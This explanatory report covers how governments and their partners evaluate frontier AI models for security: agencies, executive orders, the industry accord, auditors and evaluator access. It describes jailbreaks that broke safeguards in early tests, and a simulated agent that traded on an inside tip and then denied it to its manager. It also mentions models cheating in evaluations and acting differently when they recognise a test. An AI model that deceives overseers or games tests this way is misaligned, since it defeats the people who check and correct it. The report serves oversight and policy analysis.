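# How governments evaluate the security of frontier AI models and staff the work

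## What a government security evaluation is

A government security evaluation is a structured test, run by or for a state body, of whether an AI model could enable serious harm, resist misuse and attack, or act harmfully by itself. The United Kingdom launched the first state institute for this work in November 2023, and by May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had their own. Companies build nearly all the models tested, and in Britain and the United States they submit them by agreement, often before release.

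Government security evaluations concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because a model at the frontier one year may trail it the next, evaluators need a working rule for choosing what to test. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the UK AI Safety Institute said it selected models by estimated risk, based partly on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model was expected to be. The Institute called these measures proxies and hoped to replace them with something more rigorous.

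"Evaluation" has a narrow and a wide sense. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from an international network of testing institutes, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that evaluators present to a model. It also notes that others call a single set of tasks a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. The British institute has used the word in the wide sense from the start. Its methods include automatically graded question sets, red-teaming (in which experts probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards), tests of models acting as agents, and uplift studies, which measure how much better a person does a task with the model than without it.

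### Three meanings of "security"

"Security" covers three dangers, and officials who use the word often mean only one of them. A person may use the model to do harm, for instance to plan a biological attack or break into a company's network. The model may do harm that nobody asked for, which becomes a practical concern once a developer lets it work as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Or someone may attack the AI system itself. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that a particular trigger sets off. Someone who steals the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, has a working copy and can remove its refusals.

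When Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, he explained the new word in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) gave examples of harm that people might do with a model's help, through chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead uses "AI security" to mean protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks, and "AI safety" to mean such things as encoding alignment with human values. A model with poorly guarded weights but no dangerous knowledge would be a security problem by that definition, but hardly one by Kyle's.

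The dangers also overlap. Jailbreaks and weight theft are attacks on the system, but governments care about them mostly because they enable misuse. An evaluator who calls a model "secure" therefore tells the reader very little without naming the danger and the attacker.

### Testing ability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability evaluation measures how well a model can perform a task at its best. In an early and very small example, researchers at the UK AI Safety Institute put 101 microbiology questions to a set of language models from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over the two years. The test measured knowledge but did not show whether anybody could use the answers to make something dangerous. To get closer to that question, the Institute worked with Trail of Bits, a security firm, whose experts broke a cyber-attack into discrete tasks and compared models' performance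 on each with that of experts. They concluded that the models of the day might be able to help a novice with a limited number of tasks. But the study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it relied on expert judgement and did not measure uplift.

Safeguard evaluations measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful use. In 2023, the UK AI Safety Institute worked with the company Faculty AI to test the safeguards of language models against a range of techniques. Basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately and produced help with a dual-use task (one with both harmless and harmful applications). More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours, and in some cases the safeguards failed to trigger at all. These results are too old to describe current products, but they show that the natural way to measure safeguards is by the effort and skill an attacker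 needs.

Capability and safeguard evaluations need different versions of the same model. A safeguard test needs the version with the protections users will encounter. In a capability test, those protections can make the model look weaker than it is, because a refusal lowers the score without showing whether the model could do the task. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that developers frequently give US government evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards.

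Behavioural evaluation tests what a model does without being told to when it acts as an agent. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, built a toy environment in which a language model managed a fictional company's share portfolio. Messages from simulated colleagues told the model that the firm was in trouble and passed on an inside tip about a merger. Although the model had been told that insider trading is illegal, it traded on the tip 70% of the time. When the simulated manager asked whether it had inside information, the model often denied having any. The Institute showed this work to ministers and company heads in 2023, and cautioned that a single simulated case cannot be used to estimate how often models would behave this way in real use.

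That caution applies to behavioural tests generally. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, so NAAIMES suggests scanning transcripts for cheating and for passages in which a model remarks that it is being evaluated. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of frontier models cheating in its own evaluations.

### Scores, audits, certificates and licences

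An evaluation starts from a question, such as whether a model could help a novice attack a hospital's network. People often confuse evaluations with several related things, the closest being a benchmark score, which is the number a model gets on a fixed set of items under a fixed scoring rule. Evaluators may use a benchmark, but they must justify the step from the score to an answer. For example, the benchmark may be saturated, meaning the best models all score too high for their scores to distinguish them, or contaminated, meaning the questions were in a model's training data.

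A developer's own score is a harder case, because the developer knows its model better than anyone and may have run exactly the right test, but it also has a product to sell. The network's guidance treats a large gap between an evaluator's early results and the developer's published ones as a reason to investigate, since the model may have reached the evaluator in a degraded state, for example because of a software bug or a compressed copy. The developer's score can therefore help an outside evaluator check its setup, but it does not replace the evaluator's own test.

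An audit checks whether an organisation did what a standard requires. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test was sound), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (someone else could obtain the same result). An auditor could confirm that a company met these requirements even if its model is dangerous, because an audit examines the company's conduct rather than the model itself, which is what an evaluation tests.

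The British institute has declined to issue certificates on which other people may rely. It wrote in 2024 that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe" and that it offers its feedback without warranty. Legal caution is only part of the reason. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists, among the limits of such tests, that they cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. Evaluators who see a model complete a task know that it can, but a failure shows only that it failed with their prompts, tools and computing budget, and someone with better ones may later succeed. The search for the best prompts and tools is called elicitation, and every negative result depends on how well the evaluators did it.

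A licence is a permission that a developer must have before releasing a model. A secret government designation can resemble one. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", one above a classified threshold of cyber capability. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in a post reported by Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can decline to hand over access but cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label. He is right about the label, but the designation is not a licence, because the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing. Developers may not be free in practice, though, since the Congressional Research Service also mentions that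 the administration required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

At the opposite extreme, an evaluation produces only advice, which the developer may ignore. The UK AI Safety Institute described itself as "not a regulator" and as a secondary check, and it left release decisions to the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safety first?* (May 2024) that this arrangement was failing to provide appropriate assurance and that the government needed statutory powers. This criticism concerns what happens after a test. A finding can be correct even if nobody has the power to act on it, though that power may well affect which models an evaluator gets to see.

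*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) draws a contrast with car safety. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the standards. With frontier models, governments mostly run tests, publish some of the results and have hardly begun to set standards.

### The main bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it on 14 February 2025. It had two dozen researchers in early 2024. It now has over 100 technical staff and is still recruiting.

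Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 within NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, alongside a consortium of companies and universities, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, and by 12 October news reports were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).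 Its remit includes unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks and the search for backdoors in adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and in June the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which other agencies take part in its tests. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce began in November 2024 with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 it had drawn participants from more than ten agencies.

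The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was one of the original participants. It dates from 1952 and is by far the oldest body in the field. Its work on AI covers two of the three meanings of security. It judges which models are dangerous as hacking tools, and its AI Security Center has orders to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI technologies.

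The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and has a mandate to evaluate frontier models. It was still being set up in May 2024. Unlike the British and American centres, it is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The code of practice mentioned above sets out how developers can meet those duties.

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British,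 American and international bodies have all dropped "safety" from their names but still test models. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026.

### Three degrees of standardisation

People who call for "standardised" evaluation can mean quite different levels of agreement. The least demanding is agreement on terms, so that two institutes that both report a capability evaluation mean the same kind of test. Even this agreement is incomplete. NIST, which houses the network's American member, uses "performance optimisation" in its own draft guidance for what the network calls "capability elicitation".

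To share a procedure, the institutes would also have to choose tests in the same way, give models comparable tools and computing budgets, score answers by the same rules and keep the same records. The network's guidance covers part of this, but only for automated testing of models with existing tests. It leaves out safeguard testing, agents, behavioural tests (which it calls propensity evaluations), uplift studies and assessment by subject experts. Security judgements rely most on these tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round.

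The most demanding degree is accepting one another's results, where one government acts on another's finding without repeating the test. The network's guidance could not bring this about by itself because it excludes the interpretation of results. Joint testing is a step towards this. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models. But both took part in the assessment, so neither had to rely on the other's results alone.

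A common procedure also does not guarantee that a government will accept the results. The government may approve of the method but doubt the skill or independence of the people who applied it. It may also be unable to check their work. UK AISI, for example, has kept details of its methodology confidential to stop people from gaming the tests.

### Uneven methods and scarce staff

Government evaluation is hard to do reliably because methods differ between evaluation bodies, some kinds of test have no settled method, and few people can do the work. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but no agreed best practice for doing so. The institute said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. In November 2026, the Associated Press described CAISSI as a "tiny" division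 that had seen departures and had no permanent leader.

Inconsistent methods make the staff shortage worse by creating extra work. An institute that cannot use another's result has to run the test again, and one without a common procedure has to design, debug and validate its own. Specialists who change employers have to learn new tools and rules before they can contribute much.

The shortage of experts in turn keeps the methods uneven, because good procedure takes many hours of their time. NAAIMES wants evaluators to write down and review their experiments before they receive a model, read transcripts of failed runs, and check automatic graders against human judgement. Staff with a release date approaching will be tempted to skip some of these steps, and they have little time to negotiate standards with foreign colleagues. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited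 resources to begin with light tests and go deeper only where they find a signal. This is sensible for a single institute, but one with several biologists and one hacker will stop at a different depth in each field from one with several hackers and one biologist. Their reports on the same model may then disagree because of staffing differences. The network's guidance still leaves open whether running a test with less computing power counts as good practice.

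## How the work is divided among agencies, institutes and outside assessors

Several bodies share the work of evaluating frontier models for the United States government. CAISI, a civilian centre in the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers. The NSA decides which models count as dangerous hacking tools, and national laboratories lend experts. Six companies have also promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea divide similar work among fewer bodies. In all these countries, the agencies that know enough secrets to build a realistic test are also the ones whose work outsiders find hardest to check.

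### The TRAINS Taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute, CAISSI's predecessor, set up TRAINS in November 2024 and became its chair. The Department of Defense joined through the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Department of Homeland Security joined through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The Department of Energy brought ten national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that design American nuclear weapons.

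The taskforce's subjects include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and its membership reflects the expertise they require. An evaluator at the Commerce Department can ask a model how to build a nuclear weapon but cannot tell whether the answer is right, and secrecy law stops most of the people who can tell from explaining why. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory can grade the answer without disclosing the reasons outside the laboratory. To a lesser extent, the same is true of the NSA's knowledge of hacking. Biologists publish far more of what they know, so a civilian evaluator can do more of the biological assessment without such help.

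The members of TRAINS promised to lend expertise, equipment and other resources, develop tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. NIST announced no rule for settling disagreements among them and no power over developers. TRAINS is therefore useful for pooling experts but poorly suited to making decisions that bind all its members. The White House set up a separate arrangement to rule on which models were dangerous hacking tools.

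### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 put three officials in joint charge: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult three others: the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's assistant for science and technology; and the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, therefore had an advisory role.

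Their first task was to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA director then makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others from the defense department. Neither the Treasury nor Commerce is on this shorter list. The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. It could mean setting the threshold, as in the preceding sentence of the order, or deciding whether a particular model meets it, as in the rest of the section. Most readers take the director to have both powers, which is the natural reading if the scheme is to work.

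The officials' second task was to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government during development whether a model will meet the designation. Once a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also help the government choose those partners, which would get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

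The order counts the 30-day window back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. If partners received a model two weeks before the public, government testers could start up to 44 days before the public launch. The disclaimer of licensing power at the end of the section also covers preclearance and permits.

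The order leaves much undecided about who does the testing. The Congressional Research Service puts the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the scheme through which companies disclose their models, but warns that the resources and roles for technical work such as benchmarking are unclear. The order provides no new money. The Service also points out that a voluntary scheme may miss models if major developers stay away, the government draws the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the danger.

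The officials met their deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September the framework was still confidential, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said though that his company had submitted its Astra model and had found the process "productive". The NSA's deputy director wants access to all models but did not name the companies already in the scheme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

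It is not entirely clear from outside how the NSA's testing fits with CAISSI's. Both cover hacking, though CAISSI's published remit is unclassified evaluations. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the White House vetting would cover only American developers' top products, as Semafor noted in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. That would leave foreign models such as Kimi K3 to CAISSI. The two bodies have also worked together on guidance on AI incidents, which NSA (2026) announced in October and which the agency's security centre, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, prepared with CAISSI and CISA. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was planning to reorganise into five mission centres, one of them for AI, so the unit that runs the classified tests may soon move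 within the agency.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the accord

In October 2026 Trump added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, above the agencies. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names its four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The others are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them heads a body that tests frontier models, although Clayton's office oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

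The force's 120-day period began when it adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, so its work should finish around 12 February 2027. At that meeting, members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The charter also raises the question of whether to make such warnings a legal requirement, and the force's own report to Trump must cover standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The present division of work may therefore last only a few months.

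Clayton also runs a working group on the White House accord, together with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six companies signed the accord with Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do, form teams to run the controls, work with independent outside auditors, and appoint an independent committee to oversee the teams.

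On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed dates, which the White House published and CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls. The controls should monitor models' alignment and ensure that models do not access digital systems in unexpected ways.
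- By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for the controls are to be in place.
- By the same date, the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. This could work if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then be in a weaker position to criticise them.

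### Britain, France, Japan and South Korea

In Britain, a civilian institute, UK AISI, runs the tests with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC knows how real attackers work and advises the organisations they attack. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would draw on the NCSC's expertise and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. They also announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

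Under Section 3, the NSA judges models and the civilian side advises, the reverse of the British arrangement. The American design has an advantage for cyber tests because the NSA can build attacks into its benchmark that it would never show to a civilian institute. UK AISI can test only with what the NCSC is willing to share. But it can talk to universities, publish methods and compare notes with foreign institutes far more easily than the NSA can. It also covers biology, safeguards and behaviour as well as hacking, while the NSA's benchmark covers only hacking.

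France created its evaluation institute, INESIA, in early 2025 by bringing together four existing bodies, without giving it its own legal status. The four are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computing research institute; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government office of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. Officials from the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and from the economy ministry steer it. This arrangement lets measurement experts and hackers work on the same model at little cost, but the staff still work for four employers, each of which has other work for them.

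Japan and South Korea each placed an AI safety institute inside an existing public body. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which already worked on computer security, and brought in other ministries and national research institutes as partners. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, with a consortium of universities, companies and research bodies as partners. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis.

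The American arrangement is easier to undo because TRAINS, the classified benchmark and the Super Intelligence Force all depend on executive decisions, which a president can reverse in a day. On 20 January 2025, Trump rescinded the 2023 order on which the Biden administration had built its AI policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the new force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

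None of these institutes clearly separates the people who write a test from the people who read its results. Yet ANSSI and IPA have long done so for other products, through certification schemes for secure hardware and software. Approved laboratories do the testing, and the state body reviews their reports and issues the certificate.

### Setting the standard and judging by it

The fullest case for such a separation in the American scheme comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

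1. The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it.
2. A body that judges by its own standard is likely to miss faults in the standard.
3. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch those faults.
4. The faults matter, because the designation determines which models the government asks to see early.
5. So somebody else should take over part of the work.

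The Federation is mostly right about who holds the power. Three departments build the benchmark together, and several officials advise on the designation. But the advisers can be overruled, and the NSA probably knows more about offensive hacking than all the others combined.

Agencies that judge their own tests may miss their own faults, though this claim needs more support. If the NSA's testers give a model poor tools and it fails to break into a simulated network, the staff who chose the tools have to decide whether the failure is believable, and they are the people least likely to suspect the tools. A second risk is that a director could move the threshold after seeing a score, to spare a favoured company or catch an unpopular one. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, but because the threshold is classified, it is hard to see what public evidence there could be.

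The Federation's argument against having one body both write tests and judge by them is strongest when the tests are secret, because combining the roles then does far more damage. Many respectable bodies do both jobs. UK AISI designs tests and interprets the results. The American road safety agency does the same for cars, and few people think this makes its results worthless. A carmaker can read the agency's standards and data, and can repeat the crash test if it disputes a result. Combining the jobs also has a benefit, because people who run a test every month quickly notice when it has become too easy for models.

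It goes too far in claiming that no party has the expertise to catch errors. CISA advises on the designation, and CAISSI runs its own cyber tests. But such bodies have no duty to check the NSA's work and no right to see all of it. Developers know their own models best, but under the order the government shares its assessments with them only "as appropriate".

Wrongly placing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse than wrongly placing a model above it, because the dangerous model may reach the public without the government having examined it at all. It is also much harder to notice. A developer whose model is wrongly placed above the threshold faces some delay and trouble, and can in theory refuse to cooperate.

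Secrecy and self-judgement could have different remedies. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, points to export controls, where the government has for decades published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also proposes that developers should get written reasons for a designation and be able to appeal to another government authority. These measures would help a company that the NSA has wrongly labelled, but they wouldn't catch a dangerous model that scored too low, because no developer will appeal against a low score. Finding that mistake requires someone other than the NSA to test the model again.

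### Research centres as outside assessors

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) for this purpose. A university or non-profit company runs each FFRDC for a sponsoring government agency. Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies that section 3 puts in charge. Their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

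The Federation's plan is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud computing services. In FedRAMP, an outside assessor examines a cloud company's security and writes a report, and a federal official reads it and decides whether to approve the service. Under the Federation's plan, cleared agencies would likewise keep the final decision. However, FedRAMP assessors work from published security controls, so the cloud company knows in advance what they will check. The company also normally hires and pays the assessor. An FFRDC would depend less on the developer's money, but it would apply a standard that neither the developer nor the public can read.

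The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and resources. How much time depends on when the developer asks. The order places the designation before the 30-day window, so a developer that asks early could have its model assessed while still building it. But a model can change a great deal late in training, and a finding on an unfinished version may be out of date by release. If the developer asks late, the assessment has to fit into the window. If, for example, installing the model in a secure facility takes five days and the NSA wants a week to study the assessor's report, 18 days are left for testing, compared with 25 if the NSA did the work itself. Losing that week may be tolerable for automated tests but would be serious for tests in which human experts work alongside the model over several weeks.

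Liu responds to the question of cost by pointing out that the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The contracts and buildings do save money, and probably months of negotiation. But people who can attack a network with an AI agent are scarce, and an FFRDC that assigns them to model testing takes them away from work its sponsor has already paid for. Someone also has to pay for the computing. If developers paid, they would weaken the independence that makes the centres attractive. The order relies on existing appropriations, so the money would have to come from another defence programme unless Congress voted more.

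The larger objection is that all four candidates depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. An assessor would probably find it hard to tell its sponsor that the sponsor's threshold is wrong. The ten Energy Department laboratories in TRAINS are possible alternatives, since they are also FFRDCs but answer to a different cabinet secretary. Their experts already help evaluate models, but signing a separate finding that the NSA had to respond to would be new for them, and not all of the laboratories have the right hacking specialists.

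A smaller version of the proposal seems easier to defend than the full one. The NSA could keep testing every model submitted, while an FFRDC outside the Defense Department repeated the test on a few of them, chosen at random and mostly from those that fell below the threshold. This would not delay most releases, and it could find models wrongly placed below the threshold, a mistake that nobody has a motive to report. It would catch fewer errors than a second assessment of every model, but there may well be too few qualified people to assess every model twice.

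The Federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This part is easier to support. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access in August 2026, and none of the criteria for choosing them were public. Publishing what a trusted partner must do and how it must protect a model would help an adversary very little.

### What private auditors can replace

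The accord relies on a different kind of outsider, an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays. Such an auditor is better placed than a government evaluator to stay in the company all year, read its records, and check whether staff followed the procedures that the board approved. Much of what the accord's controls should detect, such as a model entering a computer system without authorization, may happen during training or internal use, weeks before any government tester sees the model. A 30-day review of the finished product would not reveal such incidents.

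Private testers can also measure abilities when the tests require no classified knowledge, and developers already use them alongside government agencies. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would ask both government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking ability before release, and would give outside testers guidance and security measures for the riskier work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Private testing could save time for a government short of specialists, because a public evaluator could review a good private test and repeat only the doubtful parts.

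Private auditors are much less useful when an evaluation depends on classified information. Without security clearances, they cannot compare a model's answer with a real weapon design, and they do not know which hacking methods a hostile intelligence service already has. Clearances would help, but the government would then choose and supervise the auditors, making them more like staff at federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs).

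The more familiar problem is that AI companies hire and pay their own assessors. Listed companies do the same with the accountants who check their books, and that system works fairly well because others write the accounting rules and, in the United States, a public oversight board inspects the auditors. Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to this system's risk-management methods as a model for AI. So far the accord provides for neither outside rules nor inspection. The standards due in January are internal, and the published milestones do not include a report to the government or the public.

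Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). A common body could at least make the six companies' auditors use the same measures, so that a pass would mean roughly the same thing at each company. But developers would then write the standards and also pay the auditors who apply them. American stockbrokers have a similar organisation, and a public regulator can reject or change its rules. An AI version would need a regulator with comparable power, which neither CAISSI nor the NSA has.

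An auditor's report also cannot replace a designation. An auditor might find that a company's controls are excellent while the NSA finds that its newest model can break into well-defended networks. Both could be right, because a company can run a dangerous model carefully. Somebody would still have to decide who should be allowed to use the model, and at present that decision belongs mainly to the company.

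## How evaluators get access to models, and whether it should be compulsory

A government can download and test a model without permission once the developer has published its weights. It needs the developer's help to test a closed model, or any model before its release. British and American evaluators get that help by agreement. The European Commission has been able to demand it since August 2026, and two bills in the US Congress would compel developers to open their models or records to outsiders.

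### What an evaluator needs

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary customer's account to a desk inside the company. An evaluator's conclusions depend on how much of the following the developer provides:

- A reduced-safeguard model, with refusals and filters weakened or removed. Without one, the evaluator may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.
- The safeguarded version that users will get. An evaluator who has only the reduced-safeguard model can judge how dangerous a stolen copy would be, but not how much help an ordinary customer could get.
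- Visible reasoning. Many models write out their working before they answer, and developers often hide it from customers. An evaluator who can't read it will struggle to tell a model that failed from one that held back, or to notice that a model behaved well because it had recognised the test. The written working isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, so it helps without settling the matter.
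- Information about training and about the developer's own safety tests. Without it, the evaluator cannot easily rule out a contaminated test or a faulty copy of the model.
- Enough queries. With too few, the evaluator cannot rule out an ability that shows itself only now and then.
- Enough days. Elicitation improves with practice, so after a week of failure evaluators cannot rule out success by an attacker with six months.
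- Notice of later changes. A finding applies to the version that the evaluator tested. If the developer then retrains the model, gives it new tools or loosens a filter without telling anyone, nobody can say whether the finding still holds.

Even a rare success matters, because a real attacker may need only one, but evaluators can easily underestimate how many queries they need to detect it. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyber-attack once in 100 attempts. An evaluator who tries 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing no success (0.99 to the power of 50), and needs about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. If each attempt lasts eight hours, 300 attempts take 2,400 hours in total, which is ten days with ten copies of the model running at once, or 50 days if the developer allows only two.

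The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may set a minimum speed and volume of queries, and the developer must not add constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, which protects the evaluators and prevents the developer from recording the test questions and training its next model on them.

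Developers have decent reasons to offer less access. A model with reduced safeguards is more dangerous in the wrong hands than the finished product, nobody can recall stolen weights, and training records are full of trade secrets. It therefore makes sense for evaluators to ask only for the access their question requires. For example, they don't need the weights to test whether a jailbreak works on the public version.

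### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Its successor, CAISI, has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST. Without that provision, the weapons scientists and NSA hackers in the TRAINS Taskforce could not use their most realistic test material. CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

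Forty evaluations are good evidence that companies will repeatedly hand over unreleased models without a law requiring it. The number is less useful as a measure of coverage, because CAISI did not publish how many models it had requested but not received, or how many days it had with each. Developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced safeguards, but in an unknown number of other tests, a refusal may have hidden an ability. Meta, which signed the White House accord in September, was not among the five developers in May. Developers also choose whether to make improvements after a test, and whether to give the access of up to 30 days that Executive Order 14409 invites them to provide.

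### The British access dispute

UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements, mostly with foreign companies. This became a problem on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of approved partners and UK AISI had not tested it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, its director, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons business and trade committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

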